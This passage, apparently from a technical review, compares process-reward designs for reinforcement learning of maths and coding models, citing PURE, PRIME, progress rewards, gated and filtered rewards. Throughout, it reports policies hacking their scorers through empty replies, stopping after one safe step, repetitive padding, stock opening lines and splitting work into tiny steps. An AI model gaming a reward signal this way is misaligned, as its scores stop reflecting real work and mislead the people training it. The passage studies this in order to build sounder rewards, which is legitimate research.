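In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested both the remedy and the claim of inevitability. They ran PURE's code on the same three models, with three runs per setting, but trained their own scorers from a 14-billion-parameter general model. They trained one of these scorers on the human labels in PRM800K, which PURE's scorer had also learned from.

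With this scorer, all three models learned to hack the reward, even when answers were available for 10% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps when trained on step scores alone. In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with the answers than without them. The models ended up writing empty or very short replies, which received a reward of about 0.65.

Having answers for only a tenth of the problems is a weak safeguard. If a policy solves 75% of its problems and a tenth of them have answers, the outcome reward adds an average of only 0.075 per problem. If the scorer gives an empty reply 0.65, empty replies get a higher average reward than ordinary solutions once the scorer's average for those solutions falls below about 0.57. The safeguard worked for Cheng and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but whether it works elsewhere depends on how highly the scorer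 rates an empty reply.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained their other scorer without human labels, using a language model's own probabilities that each step is right or wrong. With this scorer, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed 532 training steps on step scores alone with no sign of hacking. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when trained on the outcome reward alone. This scorer also reads a solution only up to the current step, so that limitation alone cannot explain the empty replies. Longer training might still have led to hacking.

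On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy did hack the unlabelled scorer, after about 100 steps. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and left it there for a reward of 0.99. This is the behaviour that the lowest-score rule leaves room for, since continuing could only have lowered the reward. (A later section describes a collapse to an empty opening line under yet another scorer.)

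To find out why the two scorers led to different hacks, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer the same way as the first, but with the second scorer's judgements in place of human labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead packed a complete solution into one long step, as in PURE's second hack. The researchers conclude that the pattern of the labels matters more than the training method. These runs used PURE's code and settings, so the result also shows that changing the baseline does not rule out the one-step hack.

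A program without access to the correct answers could block empty and unfinished replies by giving the lowest possible score to any reply that does not state a final answer. A policy could still write a safe opening step and then guess, but the scorer would at least have a guess to assess. PURE used no reward for format.

### A collapse with right answers

Another of Cheng and colleagues' runs collapsed even though some of its problems had answers to check against. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined rewards but doubled the step scores. Until step 360, training continued normally, and solutions with wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than those with right answers. Starting at step 361, some solutions that passed the answer check were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. By step 365, after only about five more policy updates, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

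The researchers blame these repetitive solutions, which they call pseudo-positive samples. The answer check can pass a solution that states the right answer and then repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The scorer did not penalise the repetition either, which the researchers attribute to the absence of such text from its training data. A repeated correct step is still correct, so it does not lower the solution's lowest step score.

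The team tried to fix this by giving no outcome reward to solutions that a program found highly repetitive. The program looked for long stretches of matching text within each solution. This did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program could not detect.

The timing fits the explanation, but the cause is still uncertain. Repetitive solutions with right answers could be an early sign that the policy was already breaking down, and withholding their reward did not keep the run from failing. If the run used answers for a tenth of the problems, as the team's other combined runs did, the outcome reward also applied to only about 51 of the 512 solutions in each batch. The step scores applied to all 512, at double weight.

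The step scores may therefore have contributed. PURE's approximation of the minimum slightly rewards adding high-scoring steps, and doubling the scores doubles that reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also found that policies trained on an ordinary process reward model's scores, with no answer check, wrote long, extremely repetitive solutions as their reward rose and their accuracy fell.

The outcome reward did not prevent the collapse, whatever its cause. On the problems with answers, it gave full reward to solutions that were mostly repetition. Checking answers to a few hundred problems can reveal that a policy has stopped solving them, but it does not stop the policy from padding a correct answer with unnecessary text.

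## Step scores tied to the chance of a right answer

The policies in the previous sections got high scores for text that contained no mistakes but did nothing to solve the problem, such as a heading or "Thank you." Three other designs derive the step reward from the final answer, so a step that doesn't change the chance of a right answer should earn little or nothing.

### Rewards for progress

In the first design, a step's reward is how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures that chance with a second language model, the prover, which continues the solution many times from just before and just after each step. The reward is the share of continuations from after the step that reach the right answer, minus the share from before it.

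Suppose the prover succeeds 40% of the time from the bare problem, and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time after the three steps of a solution. Each step earns the change in that chance, which gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The total, 0.5, is the last chance minus the first, because the chances in between cancel (a telescoping sum). If the policy inserts ten headings after step 1 and the prover still succeeds 50% of the time after each, every heading earns 0 and the total stays at 0.5. If each step or heading instead earned the chance itself, the three steps would earn 2.1 and the ten headings would add 5.

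When the policy corrects a mistake, the scores for the two steps also cancel out. In the pens problem, "4 × 12 = 46" might lower the prover's chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.15, and a line correcting 46 to 48 might restore it. The mistake scores −0.45 and the correction +0.45. A raw sum of step scores, by contrast, is slightly higher when the policy makes and corrects the mistake than when it avoids it.

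These are the differences that potential-based shaping uses, but Setlur and colleagues assign the credit differently. Normally a step's return includes all later rewards. The progress rewards from a given step to the end add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance just before that step. Since that chance is the same whatever the policy writes next, the progress rewards would only repeat the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step with its own progress and nothing from later steps. For each step, training uses

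Q + α × A

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A is the progress the step makes for the prover, and α is a weight. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover this rule, just as it does not cover Delta, so the progress term can change which steps training favours.

### Why the policy cannot be its own prover

If the extra reward were based on the policy's own progress, it would add no information. Training already subtracts a baseline from Q, ideally the policy's chance of success before the step, which leaves the policy's own progress. Adding α times the same quantity multiplies each update by 1 + α without changing its direction. A very weak or very strong prover is no more useful, because a step hardly changes its chance of success. The weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution, and the strong one succeeds from almost any point, even after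 a useless step.

The best provers lie in between, and the simplest way to make one is to give the policy several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to two possible next steps, which leave the policy with a 10% and a 30% chance of success per attempt.

| Prover | Chance after the weaker step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
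|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a search through partial solutions, the best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that a prover helps more when it distinguishes more sharply between the policy's possible steps, as long as its ranking of those steps doesn't conflict too much with the policy's own. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions.

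A toy experiment fits this account. A small network had to write a hidden sequence of five numbers and earned an outcome reward only if the whole sequence appeared in its output. With a suitable prover, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds, about ten times as efficiently as with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong brought no benefit.

### Training on progress

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. To avoid running the prover during this training, they first trained a scorer to predict the prover's chance of reaching a right answer, then froze it. The weight α was 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

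Test accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with the outcome reward alone on both models, and the runs with progress rewards got there in about a sixth of the training steps. The paper calls the baseline "ORM-RL", after outcome reward models, but the formula for that run uses a program that checks the answer, so the comparison is stronger than the name might suggest.

The saving in training steps does not account for the labelling. For each policy, the team collected over 300,000 partial solutions and sampled about 20 continuations from each, or about 6 million in total. The training run on the smaller model had 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions. Continuations are shorter than whole solutions, but labelling still required generating far more text than the training it sped up. A developer would have to reuse the scorer many times for a net saving.

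Progress rewards also helped the policies solve problems that they had previously failed. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the small model's chance of finding at least one right answer was more than 7 percentage points higher when trained with progress rewards than when trained on final answers alone. From 64 attempts on, the model trained on final answers did worse than the version from before reinforcement learning, which had only learned to imitate example solutions. Setlur and colleagues explain that an outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, while a progress reward still encourages the useful ones. By contrast, the Clip and Delta repairs barely changed the success rate over 16 attempts.

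The team also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. In several runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover still succeeds after that line, so the line earned a high reward without advancing the solution, much like "Understand pattern" in the padding experiment. One such policy was asked for the value of x² + y² − z² + 2xy with x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4. It restated the question in capitals, wrote that it would plug in the values and simplify, and answered −2 instead of the correct −12.

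Rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of a right answer, rather than for the chance itself, makes a difference because training uses only a few sampled steps. When the chance is already high, rewarding it directly reinforces whichever steps were sampled, even an empty line. Subtracting the chance before the step leaves the empty line with a reward near zero. If training used every step the policy could write at that point, the subtraction should make no difference, because it would lower all their rewards by the same amount.

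These runs are a limited test of whether policies can game progress rewards, because solutions could not exceed 512 tokens, which left little room for padding. The arithmetic is a stronger reason to think padding earns little, but it assumes that the scorer estimates nearly the same chance of a right answer before and after an empty step. If the scorer wrongly raises its estimate after "Let us think carefully", that line earns a reward too, although the estimate cannot rise above 1 however many such lines the policy writes.

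### Token rewards from two language models

PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*) trains the scorer only on whether final answers were right, which the answer check already determines for every solution the policy writes. It therefore samples no continuations and avoids most of the retraining work that DeepSeek cited.

The method uses two language models. One is the scorer, and the other is a frozen reference model. The score of a whole solution is

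β × log(probability of the solution under the scorer ÷ its probability under the reference)

where β is a constant, set to 0.05. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score splits exactly into one term per token:

β × log(probability of the token under the scorer ÷ its probability under the reference)

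This term is the token's reward. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −0.069.

Training requires no token labels. It adds up the terms, converts the total into a predicted chance that the answer is right, and adjusts the scorer to raise this prediction for right answers and lower it for wrong ones. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also found that adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* didn't improve results further.

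The answer determines only the total, however. For a predicted chance of 90%, the total must be about 2.2. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, the scorer can reach that by making every token about 4.5% more likely than the reference does, or by making a few tokens much more likely and leaving the rest unchanged. Both fit the label equally well, so whether the useful tokens get the reward depends on what the scorer learns from comparing many solutions. Padding gets no reward if it is equally common in right and wrong solutions, but the scorer learns to reward it if it is more common in right ones.

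Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. Training drops problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.
2. The scorer and the reference compute the token rewards.
3. The scorer trains on the same solutions, using the results of the answer check.
4. Training computes one return from the token rewards and another from the outcome reward, each with a baseline taken from the other solutions to the same problem, and adds them.
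5. The policy is updated, and the next round begins.

The policy, the scorer and the reference all start as copies of one model. At first the scorer and the reference assign the same probability to each token, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns only from final-answer rewards.

The baseline for token rewards could let the policy gain reward by writing longer solutions. As the paper describes it, training subtracts the average token reward in the other solutions from every token's reward, so the total subtracted grows with the solution's length. If that average is −0.001, a token with a reward of zero counts as +0.001, and 1,000 such tokens add as much reward as a right answer. If the average is positive, such tokens lower the total instead. Cui and colleagues do not report a policy exploiting this, though PURE's policies learned to exploit a similar baseline by writing a whole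 solution as one step. The policy here cannot merge tokens in that way.

They also describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which would mean that these rewards cannot change which policy is best. But that guarantee requires the potential to return to zero at the end, and here it ends at the scorer's total for the solution, which differs from one solution to another. The token rewards therefore leave the best policy unchanged only to the extent that the scorer's totals agree with the answer check.

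### PRIME against the outcome reward alone

Cui and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, then compared training with and without PRIME under four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 training steps. The fine-tuned model averaged 28.8% before reinforcement learning.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward alone | With PRIME |
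|---|---|---|
| RLOO (used in the main run) | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

PRIME did better in every comparison, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, with the largest gain in the main run. In that run, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.2% with PRIME and 73.2% without it, while accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.0% either way. PRIME needed 40% as many training steps to reach the same training reward. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, mostly because PRIME also updates the scorer, so it reached that reward in about half the time.

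PRIME's rewards attach to tokens, so a developer does not have to decide what counts as a step. This addresses one of DeepSeek's objections. Cui and colleagues also tried PRIME on a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes much longer solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. They did not train the model with the outcome reward alone for the same number of steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the token rewards.

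*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the log ratio from single tokens to an agent's whole actions. It says PRIME applies only to tasks with a binary outcome, though Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome reward for programming.

### Frozen and updated scorers

Cui and colleagues consider constantly updating the scorer essential. To test this, they trained a scorer in advance on 500,000 additional examples and ran PRIME with it twice, freezing it in one run and updating it in the other. They tracked how often each scorer gave a right solution a higher score than a wrong one. The frozen scorer started accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated scorer improved, and its policy did better both in training and on the benchmarks.

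The best scorer had no advance training and began as a copy of the policy's starting model. Cui and colleagues suggest that it did well because it learned only from the policy's own solutions. Without updates, it would give every token a reward of zero, so comparing it with the outcome reward alone also compares it with a frozen version of itself.

A scorer can lose accuracy without being exploited if the policy's solutions no longer resemble its training data, as apparently happened in *Math-Shepherd*. The frozen scorer's decline therefore does not prove that the policy was exploiting it. Updating the scorer helps in both cases, but a frozen scorer can still work. Setlur and colleagues' frozen scorer kept improving their policies even though the policies overtook its provers within a few updates. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. The researchers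 could not test an updated prover but expect that updating would increase the gains.

Updating the scorer from final answers also misses some gaming. It corrects the scorer when a policy's scores rise while its answers get worse. But if the policy pads solutions that still end in the right answer, those solutions are labeled as successes in the new training data, and the update can train the scorer to give padding high scores.

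### The chance that a step is right, given the earlier ones

The third design, conditional reward modelling, uses a scorer trained in advance and can work without an answer check during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Shan and colleagues, whose results for PURE appeared in the previous section, presented it in *Linking Process to Outcome* at ICLR 2026. For each step t, the scorer estimates h(t), the chance that the solution goes wrong at this step if all earlier steps were right. Under the same condition, the chance that the step is right is 1 − h(t).

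By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a whole solution of T steps is right is the product

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards of all the steps add up to log S. If the values of 1 − h(t) for a three-step solution are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9, then S is their product, 0.43. The rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11, so most of the penalty falls on the doubtful second step. They add up to −0.85, which is log 0.43.

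No step can earn more than zero, so padding can't raise the total. A harmless step that the scorer rates 99.9% safe lowers it by 0.001. But like Clip and the lowest-score rule, this reward makes short solutions less risky. A reply such as "Thank you." could get a reward close to zero, the highest possible, if the scorer rated it almost certainly safe.

The scorer was trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. Training raises S for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones. For the wrong ones, it also teaches the scorer to locate the first wrong step. The step labels used for this come from sampled continuations, so the scorer inherits some of their errors. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the scorer picked a right one 56.6% of the time after training with all the step labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. Majority voting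 reached 44.8%.

To test resistance to hacking, Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained policies with no answer check, using the same starting model and problems as in their tests of PURE. They measured repetition as the share of two-word or three-word sequences that had already appeared in the same solution. An ordinary process reward model led to the long, repetitive solutions mentioned in the previous section, as did PQM, a scorer that learns to rank steps against one another. One policy, asked for the sum of the first nine terms of a sequence, set up the problem correctly, then repeatedly wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" and ended in fragments such as "Let9". With the conditional scorer, repetition stayed low and accuracy kept rising.

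A repetition count would miss a policy that repeats itself in different words, as one of PURE's did, so the rising accuracy is the stronger evidence. The comparison also mixes two changes, since the ordinary scorer's rewards can accumulate and the conditional scorer's cannot. Zhang, Shan and colleagues separated them by taking the logarithm of the other two scorers' scores, which puts the same ceiling of zero on each step. The policies then failed in the opposite way, and their solutions became very short. The form of the reward alone is therefore not enough, and the way the conditional scorer learns must contribute to its stability. (A third variant, which paid 1 − h(t) without the logarithm, also failed. Its reported accuracy is identical to one of the others on four of six benchmarks, so that table may contain an error.)

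The next table compares policies trained with and without the answer check. The first average covers six mathematics benchmarks. The second leaves out AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, which have only 30 or 40 problems each.

| Reward in training | Answer check used | Average of six | Average of the three larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | No | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| PURE | No | 42.2 | 47.8 |
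| Conditional reward model | No | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Outcome reward alone | Yes | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| PRIME | Yes | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| PURE | Yes | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| Conditional reward model | Yes | 49.7 | 55.2 |

Without the answer check, the conditional scorer did clearly better than the other scorers and at least as well as the outcome reward. Much of its nearly five-point lead over the outcome reward comes from AIME 2024, where the policy solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 9 under the outcome reward. Adding the answer check lowered the 13 to 10, which suggests that luck played a part. On the larger benchmarks, the lead is only 1.5 points. The scorer's training labels still come from known answers, but the method doesn't need answers to the problems used in reinforcement learning.

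PRIME's advantage over the outcome reward was much smaller here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. It was 0.8 points across all six benchmarks together, but PRIME was slightly behind on the three larger ones.

### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

All three designs reduce the reward for steps that do nothing, but they may not penalise wrong steps in solutions that end with the right answer. Step rewards were originally meant to remove this fault, and the pens problem suggests that these designs can make it worse.

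Suppose that, in the flawed positive with the lines 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 15 = 33, the prover succeeds 60% of the time before and after the plan in step 1, and 15% of the time after the false product. The false subtraction then gives the right final answer, so the chance rises to 100%. The progress rewards for the three steps are 0, −0.45 and +0.85. The first error gets a penalty, but the second earns the largest reward in the solution. If the solution instead continued correctly from 46 to 31, the subtraction would earn −0.15, because the chance would fall from 15% to zero. At the weight of 5 that Setlur and colleagues used for their smaller model, the false subtraction would earn a bonus of 4.25 on top of the outcome reward.

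PRIME would probably do much the same. In the group of eight solutions from the first section, the false product appears in one solution with the right answer and four with a wrong answer, so its reward would tend to fall. The false subtraction appears only in a solution with the right answer, so the scorer would learn to give it a higher probability.

In conditional reward modelling, Zhang, Shan and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. By that definition, a solution with a right answer contains no wrong step, so the method trains the scorer to treat every step in it as correct, even if some contain mistakes. The step labels cannot correct this, because the method uses them only for solutions with wrong answers.

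Setlur and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that step rewards should improve final accuracy, and that a policy may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Cui and colleagues list right answers with incorrect reasoning as one problem with outcome rewards, but they train their scorer only on those rewards.

None of the three papers measured how often the trained policies reached right answers through wrong steps. Cui and colleagues measured a scorer's accuracy by how well it told right final answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Shan and colleagues came closest, with two example solutions in which their scorer's estimate dropped at the first labelled error and stayed low, though these examples test the scorer rather than the policy. They also found that phrases such as "let's check" became more common in the policy's solutions during training, but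 they didn't show whether the checks found any errors.

Work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 gives some reason for optimism, since their outcome reward model largely agreed with human step labels without having trained on any. A scorer can learn to recognise wrong steps from final answers because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. It should therefore be least reliable on faulty methods that often succeed, such as guessing and checking. To test this, researchers would need people to check the steps in a few hundred right-answer solutions from each policy, as Uesato and colleagues did.

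## Letting the answer check limit what step scores can do

The designs in the previous section change the reward a step can receive. A developer can also keep the same scorer and change how its scores are combined with the outcome reward, so that high step scores can't make up for a wrong answer. Several rules do this, and they differ most in how they treat flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps.

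### Four solutions to one problem

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the pens problem, in which Mara buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15. As before, an accurate scorer gives 0.9 to sound steps and 0.1 to the rest.

- **Right and sound:** the correct plan, 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.
- **Right but flawed:** the correct plan, 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 15 = 33. The scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.
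- **Wrong with a good beginning:** the correct plan, 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 15 = 32. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.
- **Wrong throughout:** a plan to add the boxes to the pens, 4 + 12 = 16, 16 − 15 = 1. The scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The table shows the reward each rule would give. The fourth row shows advantages instead, because its rule sets them directly.

| Rule | Right and sound | Right but flawed | Wrong, good beginning | Wrong throughout |
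|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain addition of step scores | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Gating: the average score counts only if the answer is right | 1.9 | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate comparison of right answers (advantage) | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Filtering: train on one right and one wrong solution | 1 | left out | left out | 0 |
| Credit up to the first error | 1 | 1 | 0.5 for steps 1 and 2, 0 for step 3 | 0 |
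| Step scores only if every answer is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain addition ranks the four solutions sensibly until the policy starts padding. Four harmless steps that score 0.9 each would raise the last solution from 0.3 to 3.9, above the sound one. Under the other rules, padding cannot raise a wrong solution above a right one in this group. But only gating, separate comparison and filtering treat the flawed positive differently from the sound solution. The last two rules don't, because they apply step scores only to wrong answers.

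### Process rewards only for right answers

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used gating to train a model that writes programs. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) The policy writes its reasoning and then a program, and earns

F + R + R × P

where F is 1 if the output has the required format and R is 1 if the program passes every test. P is a learned model's score, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning as a whole, so this scorer does not rate single steps. Apart from the format reward, a failing program earns 0 and a working one at least 1. The limit on P also matters. If the gate let through a raw sum of step scores, the longest of the right solutions would win.

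The scorer's training data came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which wrote reasoning for coding problems and then produced better and worse versions of it, for instance by removing redundant steps or inserting a factual error. The scorer learned to give the better version in each pair a higher score.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on about 24,000 coding problems. Its average accuracy on four coding benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with the format and outcome rewards alone, and 58.5% after training with the gated reward. On LiveCodeBench, one of the four, the gain from the gated reward came from the easy and medium problems, and accuracy on the hard ones was 9.7% after either kind of training.

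They then removed the gate and added P to every solution's reward. P rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while accuracy stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied P by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one over a 500-step experiment. Under the soft gate, a program that passes 80% of its tests still gets 0.72 for reasoning rated 0.9.

This is good evidence that the gate prevents one kind of hacking, but weaker evidence that the scorer improved the reasoning. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the scorer rated the sound one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs are hard, since even GPT-4-Turbo was right on only 63.7%. Fan and colleagues did not check whether flawed reasoning became rarer in programs that pass. They give example solutions and report that the policy trained with P wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than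 the one trained without it, which at least rules out general padding.

The gate also does not check whether the program follows from the reasoning. A policy could write a polished explanation, then a program that works for unrelated reasons, and receive both rewards.

The same scorer, trained only on code, seemed to help in mathematics too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% over three benchmarks with the gated reward and 48.0% without it. But 2.2 points of that 3.5-point gain come from AIME 2024, where the policy solved ten problems instead of eight. MATH-500 accuracy did not change.

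### Comparing right answers with one another

GRPO learns from differences within a group of solutions, so a group in which every answer is right provides no training signal. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *PAPO* that such groups become common as a policy improves. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the outcome reward, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

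The method adds two advantages. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, which standardises the reward R over the whole group. The process advantage standardises a quality score over only the solutions with correct answers. It is zero for solutions with wrong answers, and also for a correct solution that is the only one in its group.

The marks come from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's whole solution. It gives 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with small omissions or errors, and 0 for fatal flaws. (The next section covers this kind of grading.)

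Tan and colleagues also tried the simplest gate, which multiplies R by the mark. Its best OlympiadBench result was 46.7%, barely above the outcome reward alone, while separate comparison reached 51.3%. To see how the two differ, suppose four of eight answers are right, and their marks are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Rule | Right, mark of 1 | Right, mark of 0.5 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R × mark, standardised once | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
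| Separate comparison | +1.58 | −0.73 | −1.00 |

With separate comparison, training discourages the solution with half marks nearly as much as the wrong ones. That could be right for a flawed positive, but here the judge found only a small omission. A mark of 0 would have given the same advantages, because standardising rescales any gap to the same size.

The size of the group also affects whether right answers always get a higher advantage than wrong ones. With eight solutions, the number Tan and colleagues used, they do, though sometimes only slightly. With sixteen solutions, eight of them right, a single right answer with a lower mark than the other seven would get an advantage of −1.65, while the wrong answers would get −1.

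Tan and colleagues ran some of the more careful experiments in this literature, training five starting models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems, with three seeds for each model. Separate comparison raised the average over six benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.3 points and scored higher in 28 of 30 individual comparisons. A larger judge with a five-level scale raised the 7-billion-parameter model's OlympiadBench result from 51.3% to 54.7%.

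When the marks were the only reward, with no answer check, accuracy rose to 44.0% by step 300. Solutions then grew longer, and soon after step 600 accuracy fell to 2.4% as the average mark approached its maximum. The researchers asked the collapsed policy to find every positive integer n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. All three of its attempts began properly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved that instead.

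To test the judge, three people marked 500 solutions by the untrained 7-billion-parameter model without seeing the judge's marks. Of these, 332 had right answers, and on those the judge agreed with the majority 94.6% of the time. Based on the published percentages, about 13 of the 332 had flaws that people marked as fatal. The judge gave 0 to ten of these and full marks to one. It detected flaws at a much higher rate than the early step scorers did, but there were few cases and the judge had a reference solution to compare against.

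Tan and colleagues did not repeat this exercise on the trained policies, so the effect on flawed positives is unknown. They found that, on problems both policies solved, 47.7% of solutions included an explicit check of the answer after training with the marks, compared with 22.7% after training without them. Checking is useful, but a solution that includes a check can still have a wrong step.

### Using the scores to choose what to train on

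Step scores can also be kept out of the reward and used only to filter the training data. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Beyond Correctness* and called it PROF, for process consistency filter. The policy generates more solutions than training needs, and the filter ranks the correct and incorrect ones separately by their average step score. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest averages and the incorrect ones with the lowest, while maintaining a balance between the two groups. The policy then trains on the remaining solutions with the usual outcome reward.

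In the pens example, a filter that keeps one solution of each kind would keep the sound one and the one that is wrong throughout. It would drop the flawed positive, so that solution's false steps would not be reinforced. Under gating, the flawed positive would still have an advantage of +0.66, compared with +1 under the outcome reward alone. The filter would also drop the wrong solution with a good beginning, so its two sound steps would not be penalized. Like gating, though, the filter does not discourage the flawed positive, and it withholds reinforcement only when the policy has written a better solution.

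Training reinforces solutions that reach the right answer and pass the filter, so it still favours whatever raises the average step score, including padding. Six extra steps that each score 0.95 would lift the flawed positive's average from 0.37 to 0.76, above a sound solution that the scorer happens to rate at 0.7. The policy gains less from padding than it would under a raw sum, because a higher score has no further effect once a solution is in the training set.

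### Credit for the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many correct steps an outcome reward penalises, using 3,000 wrong solutions that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps.

They also tested whether these beginnings are worth keeping, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. The comparison favours continuing, though, because the model wrote 32 continuations from each beginning, which allowed up to 1,024 further tries on a problem with 32 failed attempts.

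Their rule uses a frozen step scorer, but only to find the first error in a wrong solution. The rewards are

- 1 at the end of a solution with a right answer,
- α at the end of the correct beginning of a solution with a wrong answer,
- 0 everywhere else.

The main experiments set α to 0.5, so steps before the first error have a return of 0.5, and the first error and everything after it have 0. Training then subtracts the group's average, which is 0.58 in the pens example if the steps are of equal length. The two sound steps in the third solution get −0.08 and the false subtraction gets −0.58, whereas an outcome reward would have given all three −0.5. Sound steps before an error get a positive advantage only when the group's average is below 0.5, so the rule helps most on problems that the policy usually fails. For a model that had already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues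 replaced any negative advantage in the correct beginning of a solution with zero.

A toy calculation in the paper illustrates the possible benefit. If each of H steps offers two choices and only one path leads to the right answer, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with H under an outcome reward, but only slightly faster than H when correct beginnings earn credit. The proof assumes that the detector always finds the first error.

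The real detector was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which counted the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. On 1,700 wrong-answer solutions from ProcessBench, it found the right step 63.2% of the time, stopped too early 25.0% of the time, stopped too late 7.3% of the time, and found no error 4.5% of the time. Stopping early only withholds credit from some sound steps, and a solution with no detected error gets no credit. Stopping late is harmful because the first error then gets the same credit as the sound steps before it.

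Under the first version of the rule, the policy learned a familiar hack: splitting its work into many tiny steps. It could do this because the prompt included an instruction to number the steps, and the software identified each step by its label. An error near the end of a long step removes the credit for the whole step, but if the policy splits that step into five, the first four may keep their credit. On one problem about composite functions, a policy trained this way wrote 26 steps, while one trained with the later version of the rule wrote four.

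Liu and colleagues reduced the splitting by placing the reward earlier, before the last stretch of the correct beginning. They made this stretch as long as the problem text. Labels written just before the error now come after the reward, so they earn nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the step format and that the length of the stretch may not suit other settings.

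They trained three Qwen3 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One baseline mixed the rewards directly, weighting the average step score at 0.8 and the outcome at 0.2. In the pens example, that mixture gives the wrong solution with a good beginning a reward of 0.51 and the flawed positive 0.49. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks, in per cent.

| Reward in training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
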